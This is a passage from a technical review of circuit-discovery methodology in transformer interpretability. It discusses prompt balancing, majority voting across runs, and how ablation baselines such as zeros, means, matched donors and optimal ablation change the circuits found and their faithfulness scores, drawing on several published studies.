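#### Balanced pools

Another option is to fix the share of each group. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines IOI as an equal mix of ABBA and BABA prompts. Fixing the shares matters most in small samples. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses 25 prompts with mixed templates to find the IOI circuit. If someone draws 25 prompts at random from two equal groups, the share of each group has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In the first example, a deviation of that size would alone shift the average effect by about 0.2.

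With 100 prompts, fixing each template's share at 50% reduces the standard error in that example from 0.11 to 0.05. Two researchers' results would then be closer together, but the average effect would still be zero, which describes neither group. The equal split is also a choice, since ABBA and BABA sentences may not be equally common in ordinary text.

#### Results for each group

Reporting results separately for each name order, such as +1 for BABA and −1 for ABBA, shows opposite effects that can cancel in a pooled average. This requires more prompts, because each group needs enough for a stable estimate. With 15 templates and two name orders, there are 30 groups, so 100 prompts per group makes 3,000 in total.

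The researcher also has to know the groups. When the groups aren't clear from the templates, clustering the prompts by their connection scores can suggest some, much as Wu and colleagues' comparison of individual circuits did. Clustering algorithms can find groups even in random noise, so it is safer to define the groups using half of the prompts and compare their effects using the other half.

#### Connections found in most runs

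Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the circuit search at least three times on new data and keeping the connections found in most runs. They suggest at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more. This removes connections found by chance in a single run, but it takes a lot of compute. Their 75 ACDC circuits required about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 per circuit.

The majority-vote rule works when all the runs sample the same mechanism, but it can delete a real mechanism when the runs use different templates. If two of three runs use template A and the third uses template B, the rule removes every connection specific to B. If the runs are split equally between two templates that share no connections, no connection gets a majority and the circuit is empty.

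Voting within each template first avoids this. The researcher can then run each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts, using baselines that match those prompts. A pooled circuit is reasonable if the circuits transfer in both directions, even when their overlap is low. Otherwise, each template needs its own circuit.

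## How the choice of baseline changes the circuit that is found

Even after separating prompts by template, researchers still have to choose what to write into the rest of the model. They use a baseline both to search for the circuit and to test it. Some studies keep the circuit fixed and change the baseline used to test it, and others repeat the search with each baseline.

### Testing one circuit with different baselines

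Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit in 2024. When they replaced whole heads, activations from single ABC prompts gave lower faithfulness than means over 100 ABC prompts (p = 0.00001). The difference was not statistically significant when they replaced individual connections instead.

That doesn't make replacing connections safer than replacing heads. Replacing connections gave much higher scores, and the median was well over 100% when the test also followed the circuit's token positions. This position-specific test matches the IOI study's claim most closely, because the study's circuit consists of particular connections at particular positions.

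The baseline mattered more for connections in another circuit that Miller and colleagues tested. This circuit completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. When they replaced connections, means gave significantly better results than single donors. The original researchers had replaced whole components using single donors. If they had replaced connections instead, they might have trusted their circuit less with single donors and more with means.

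#### A floor that moves with the baseline

The largest gap came from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each donor prompt named an athlete who plays a different sport from the athlete in the original prompt. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. With single donors, accuracy was 0%, because the donor's activations pushed the model towards the wrong sport every time. The circuit also scored 0% with single donors. Its discoverers wanted to find where the model looks up the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute their claim.

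An accuracy of 60% would therefore mean different things under the two baselines. Mueller and colleagues allow for this in their benchmark, MIB, by measuring faithfulness from the score of a fully ablated model:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the output metric, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the full model's accuracy were 100% and a circuit's were 60%, the formula would give (60 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 0.40 with means and 0.60 with single donors. MIB uses logit differences instead of accuracy, but the adjustment works the same way. It corrects for differences in *m*(∅), but the baseline can still affect how the circuit itself behaves.

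#### Zeros and means in newer models

Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about whole circuits whether they used zeros or means over corrupted prompts. In their models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, the drops in accuracy under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 across 180 combinations of model, tested task and ablated circuit.

The average necessity scores were also similar. The paper's necessity score is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of random components of the same number and kind, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. For circuits found with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, the average was 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, but only by 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 points with means.

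Both tests used the same circuits, so these results apply only to evaluation. A new search with means as the baseline might have found other components. The drops also varied widely between tasks, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### A connection that matters only under zeros

Changing the baseline can change which circuit is correct. One example is the Tracr model for the task Miller and colleagues call X-Proportion, which outputs the share of x's so far at each position. An MLP marks the x's, and an attention head averages these marks over the current and earlier positions. The head gets the marks from the MLP but reads the position encodings directly from the input.

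The question is whether the direct connection from the input to the head belongs to the circuit. The table uses one of the study's prompts and its corrupted partner. For the last row, we assume the head spreads its attention evenly over all five characters when it has no position encodings.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | y | x | z | x | w |
| Right output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
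| Donor prompt | z | w | w | y | x |
| Output with the connection patched from the donor | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Output with the connection set to zero | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Patching the connection changes nothing, because the donor has the same five position encodings. Setting the connection to zero instead removes the head's information about which characters came earlier, so it outputs the average for the whole sequence at every position. The mean squared error rises from 0 to about 0.04.

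The connection from the input to the MLP, by contrast, belongs to the circuit under either baseline. Patching it from the donor makes the MLP mark the donor's x's, and the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.20.

The disagreement about the direct connection comes from how the task is defined, not from noise or a poor search method, since we know exactly how this model works. The connection belongs to the circuit if the task includes working out where each character is, but not if the task takes the positions as given. We can't tell from the prompts alone which of these tasks the researcher means.

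### Searching again with each baseline

The table shows 2026 results from Méloux and colleagues, who varied the baseline used to search for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used EAP-IG and the same way of combining scores in every case. The "patching" baseline uses activations from a matched donor, "mean" pools positions when averaging, and "mean-positional" averages each position separately. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

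| Task | Baseline | Connections | Circuit error | Overlap with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Patching | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| Greater-Than | Mean | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| Greater-Than | Mean-positional | 33 | 0.41 | 0.298 |
| IOI | Patching | 7 | 0.69 | 0.182 |
| IOI | Mean | 7 | 0.72 | 0.182 |
| IOI | Mean-positional | 6 | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Patching | 25 | 0.75 | 1.000 |
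| Subject–verb agreement | Mean | 24 | 0.73 | 0.960 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Mean-positional | 22 | 0.73 | 0.808 |

The last column measures each circuit's overlap with a median circuit, not its accuracy. For each task, Méloux and colleagues ran seven settings, including the three shown here, and compared each circuit with the median of the seven. At least one circuit per task has an overlap of exactly 1, so the median is itself one of the seven, presumably the one most similar to the rest. A different selection of settings could have given a different median. On IOI, the mean-positional circuit matches the median perfectly but has the highest error of the seven.

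#### Connections in common

Because the median is one of the circuits in the table, we can work out how many connections the others share with it. If two circuits have *a* and *b* connections and a Jaccard index of *J*, the number they share is

$$\frac{J(a+b)}{1+J}$$

For Greater-Than, patching with matched donors finds 16 connections and patching with the mean finds 28. The overlap between the two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all distinct connections in either, is 0.571. This implies 0.571 × 44/1.571 = 16 shared connections, so the mean finds all 16 of the matched-donor connections, and the overlap is below 1 only because the mean also finds 12 others. The position-by-position mean differs more, since only 14 of its 33 connections are among the 28.

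The same calculation works for the other models that Méloux and colleagues tested. In GPT-2 small, patching and the mean gave identical circuits of 20 connections for IOI. For the same task in Llama-3.2-1B, the five connections found with the mean were all among the seven found with patching. In six of the seven comparisons, the two circuits were identical or one contained the other. The published overlaps aren't enough to tell whether this is also true of the seventh, IOI in the instruction-tuned model.

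Separating the positions changed the circuit more on some tasks than on others. For IOI in the instruction-tuned model, two of the six mean-positional connections also appeared in the patching circuit, compared with 21 of 22 for subject–verb agreement. The circuits are small, and each comparison uses one circuit per setting, so part of the difference could be the kind of sampling noise that bootstrap resampling reveals.

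The scoring method can matter as much as the baseline. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which uses a modified gradient, on the same pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23.

#### The figure of 0.086

Méloux and colleagues also report an overlap of just 0.086 between two Greater-Than circuits. One was found with "mean" as the baseline and by summing the scores, the other with "patching" and by taking their median. Because both settings changed, the low overlap can't be attributed to the baseline alone.

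Changing only the baseline lowered the overlap between the circuits from 1 to 0.571, with 16 connections in common. Also changing how the scores are combined lowered it to 0.086, with three connections shared between circuits of 28 and 10. Slightly more than half of the total drop came at the second step. Testing the fourth combination, the mean baseline with median scores, would show whether the order of the steps matters.

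#### One circuit with two errors

The circuit errors in the table need the same caution. One of the four other settings for IOI combined patching with median scores. It found the same six connections as the mean-positional baseline, since both circuits match the median exactly, yet the error was 0.69 with patching and 0.82 with the mean-positional baseline. The difference must come from the test, probably because Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit with the baseline they had used to find it.

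For Greater-Than, five different circuits found with patching had between 10 and 23 connections, and all had an error of 0.20. For IOI, five circuits with 3 to 12 connections all had an error of 0.69. The error hardly depended on which connections were in the circuit. So the Greater-Than error of 0.41 for mean-positional, about twice that for patching, may reflect how much this baseline damages the rest of the model rather than the quality of the circuit.

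### Searching with three baselines and testing with one

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every circuit with matched donors. They had searched for the circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP), using matched donors, means or the trained constants of optimal ablation as baselines.

Their main score covers ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They plot the faithfulness *f* against size and measure the area between this curve and the line at *f* = 1:

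$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections. CMD stands for circuit–model distance, and 0 is the best score. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1. These are some of the results:

| Task and model | Matched donor | Mean | Optimal ablation | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
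| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | – | 0.69 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.07 | – | 0.75 |
| Science questions (harder set), Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.20 | – | 0.74 |

Circuits found with matched donors did better than those found with means in all eleven combinations of task and model, and better than those found with optimal ablation in all three where Mueller and colleagues could run it. They say they expected this result because the test also used matched donors, which gave circuits found that way an advantage.

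The score also barely reflects how well a method does on small circuits. The interval from 20% to 100% of the connections makes up 80% of the area, so a method could do badly on circuits with 1% of the connections and still score almost as well.

Mueller and colleagues trained a model to carry out IOI with a known circuit, so they could score each method without using a baseline in the test. The score measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Means scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and matched donors 0.73, so matched donors no longer came first.

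The gaps are small and come from one model. Exact patching with matched donors scored 0.28 on the same test, below the 0.44 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be partly because they ran exact patching on fewer examples. These results weaken the case that matched donors find better circuits, but they are not enough to conclude that averages do.

### Circuits trained for each baseline

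In 2024, Li and Janson instead trained a separate set of GPT-2 small circuits for each baseline and tested each set with the baseline used to train it. Their search method uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep, and for optimal ablation it learns the constants at the same time. They varied the penalty on circuit size to plot loss (how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's) against the number of connections.

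They tested two kinds of single donor. A random donor is any other IOI prompt, while a matched donor is the receiving prompt with its names replaced by random, distinct ones. The table scales their IOI results so that the loss under optimal ablation is 1. The middle column gives the loss for the median head or MLP replaced on its own, and the last column gives the loss for circuits of 1,000 connections.

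| Baseline | One component | Circuit of 1,000 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 | – |
| Random donor | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Matched donor | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Optimal ablation | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of single donor are at opposite ends of the range for circuits, with the mean between them, so whether single donors do more or less damage than means depends on which kind is used. A matched donor keeps the sentence and changes only the names, so it conflicts less with the rest of the model. Unlike optimal ablation, it also leaves some information about the receiving prompt in place.

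The choice of baseline changes the ranking of components less than it changes the size of the loss. Li and Janson compared each baseline's ranking with the one from matched donors and found rank correlations of 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both random donors and means, and 0.59 for zeros. A researcher who only wants a list of the most important components may therefore get similar lists from several baselines, with zeros the most likely to give a different one.

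#### How good are the circuits found by hand?

The choice of baseline also changed how far other circuits outperformed the ones earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had a 29% lower loss. Under the other baselines, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-made circuit. For Greater-Than, the corresponding figures were 42% and 70–84%.

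Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation. The hand-made circuits come from a detailed study of the model and probably contain the important parts, so they should score well on a good test. On this view, they score lower with the other baselines because the inserted values themselves do damage.

But the earlier objection to fitted constants applies here too. They may make up for some of what a weaker circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good and mediocre circuits. Comparing the hand-made circuits with random ones of the same size would help, because the test would not be much use if random circuits scored almost as well.

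### When the search and the test use different baselines

Li and Janson found that optimal ablation performed best, while Mueller and colleagues found that it did no better than mean ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Li and Janson changed the baseline in both the search and the test, so the lower loss with optimal ablation could come from better circuits, an easier test or both. Mueller and colleagues changed the baseline only in the search and tested with matched donors. They also learned the constants separately from the circuit to save computation, so they did not test the full method.

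X-Proportion shows the effect a mismatch can have in each direction. Suppose a search with matched donors finds a circuit that leaves out the direct connection from the input to the head, while a search with zeros finds one that includes it.

| Baseline in the search | Tested with a matched donor | Tested with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Matched donor | Right output | Wrong output |
| Zeros | Right output, with a connection it doesn't need | Right output |

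In the top right cell, the circuit looks unfaithful although the search worked correctly. In the bottom left cell, the circuit gets a perfect score but looks larger than necessary, which isn't evidence of a fault in the search method either.

This mistake affected a comparison in the paper that introduced ACDC. The paper tested ACDC and two other search methods on X-Proportion and a second Tracr model. All three methods used or approximated single donors, but the paper judged them against the circuits needed under zeros, so none fully recovered the "correct" circuits. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits needed under single donors as the correct ones, and changed the two methods other than ACDC to score connections. All three methods then recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

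The same problem arises whenever researchers judge a new method by comparing its results with an older circuit. Miller and colleagues list the set-ups of seven well-known studies, and no two are the same. Only the IOI study tested its circuit with means, and it had used single donors for the search. If a new method finds different connections, it may be worse, or its set-up may test something slightly different.

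A mismatch between the search and test baselines can still be informative if it is deliberate. Li and Subramani searched with corrupted prompts and tested with zeros and means, and their main conclusion held under both. To separate the baseline's effect on the search from its effect on the test, a researcher would search with each baseline and test every resulting circuit with all of them. With four baselines, that takes 16 tests for each task. If the circuits found with one baseline scored well under all four, searching with that baseline probably produces better circuits. If each circuit scored best under its own baseline, the scores would mostly reflect the match between search and test.

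### Runs, storage and matched pairs

Most baselines take a similar number of runs. Suppose a researcher tests 100 circuits in GPT-2 small on 100 prompts of 15 tokens each. The outputs of all heads and MLPs at one position come to 18,432 numbers, and each number takes four bytes. All the options need 10,000 patched runs, plus the following:

| Baseline | Extra runs | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | None | None |
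| Matched donor for each prompt | 100 | 111 MB |
| One set of means from 100 donors | 100 | 1.1 MB |
| Means for 15 templates, 100 donors each | 1,500 | 17 MB |
| Optimal ablation | Training for each circuit | 0.07 MB per circuit |

The storage figure for optimal ablation assumes one constant per component for all positions. Matched donors need the most storage because every receiving prompt has its own values. The researcher can avoid storing these values by running the donors again for each circuit, which would add 9,900 runs here. On large models with long prompts, rerunning the donors may be the only practical option.

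Optimal ablation takes much more compute than the other baselines because it requires training for each circuit. If training took 500 steps with 20 prompts each, every circuit would need 10,000 forward and backward passes, or a million for all 100 circuits. This is why Li and Janson could not combine it with ACDC, which tests thousands of candidate circuits one after another. Mueller and colleagues also found it too slow for their larger models.

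The scoring method usually affects how much compute a search takes more than the baseline does. Mueller and colleagues used five steps for their integrated-gradient methods. The version that changes the inputs needs passes in proportion to the number of steps, while the version that changes activations layer by layer needs that many passes for each layer. In a 32-layer model, that is roughly 160 passes instead of 5.

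#### Writing the pairs

The main drawback of matched donors is often the time researchers spend making them. For some tasks, a program can produce pairs easily. For addition, Li and Subramani paired each problem with another one chosen at random. For logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the program had to find a small change that reversed the answer. For Greater-Than, the usual method changes the starting year to one ending in "01", so that nearly any later year is a valid completion.

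Each of these solutions works only for its own task. Li and Janson point out that someone has to decide what information the donor should leave out, and that more general behaviours may have no suitable pairs. For writing fluent English, for example, it is hard to say what an ordinary paragraph should be paired with.

A researcher who uses a mean over corrupted prompts doesn't have to pair each corrupted prompt with a receiving prompt. Zeros, means over ordinary task prompts and optimal ablation require no corrupted prompts.

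### Can one baseline be right?

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher also chooses an ablation and a metric. Li and Janson argue that some baselines measure a component's importance better than others. These positions are closer than they sound, because Li and Janson start from a specific question: how well could the model do on a task without this component, if everything else stayed the same?

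For that question, some baselines are better than others. Zeros, an overall mean and a random donor can all add loss from spoofing to the loss from the missing information. When this happens, a researcher who reports the total as the component's importance overestimates it, however clearly they describe the method. In this sense, Li and Janson are right that the choice isn't merely a matter of preference.

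The best constant depends on the prompts. Every IOI prompt ends where a name should follow, so the constant can give later layers the information that a name comes next. On ordinary text, the same constant would usually be wrong. A component that carries this information would therefore seem unimportant on IOI prompts but could seem important on ordinary text.

With optimal ablation, as with means, the direct connection in X-Proportion seems essential when all positions share a single constant and can seem unnecessary when each position has its own. The researcher still has to decide whether finding the positions is part of the task.

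A matched donor is the natural choice for finding what carries the difference between two prompts. The goal here isn't to remove all of a component's information, so it helps that the donor leaves the information shared by the prompts in place. Optimal ablation removes that shared information too, so its lower loss doesn't make it a better choice for this question.

Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros as the baseline when the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name. That aim is reasonable, but zeros also cause damage unrelated to producing a name, as the ninefold loss for the median component suggests. A mean over ordinary text would also remove the signal that a name comes next, without forcing every component to an arbitrary value, though it would still have the drawbacks of pooled means described earlier.
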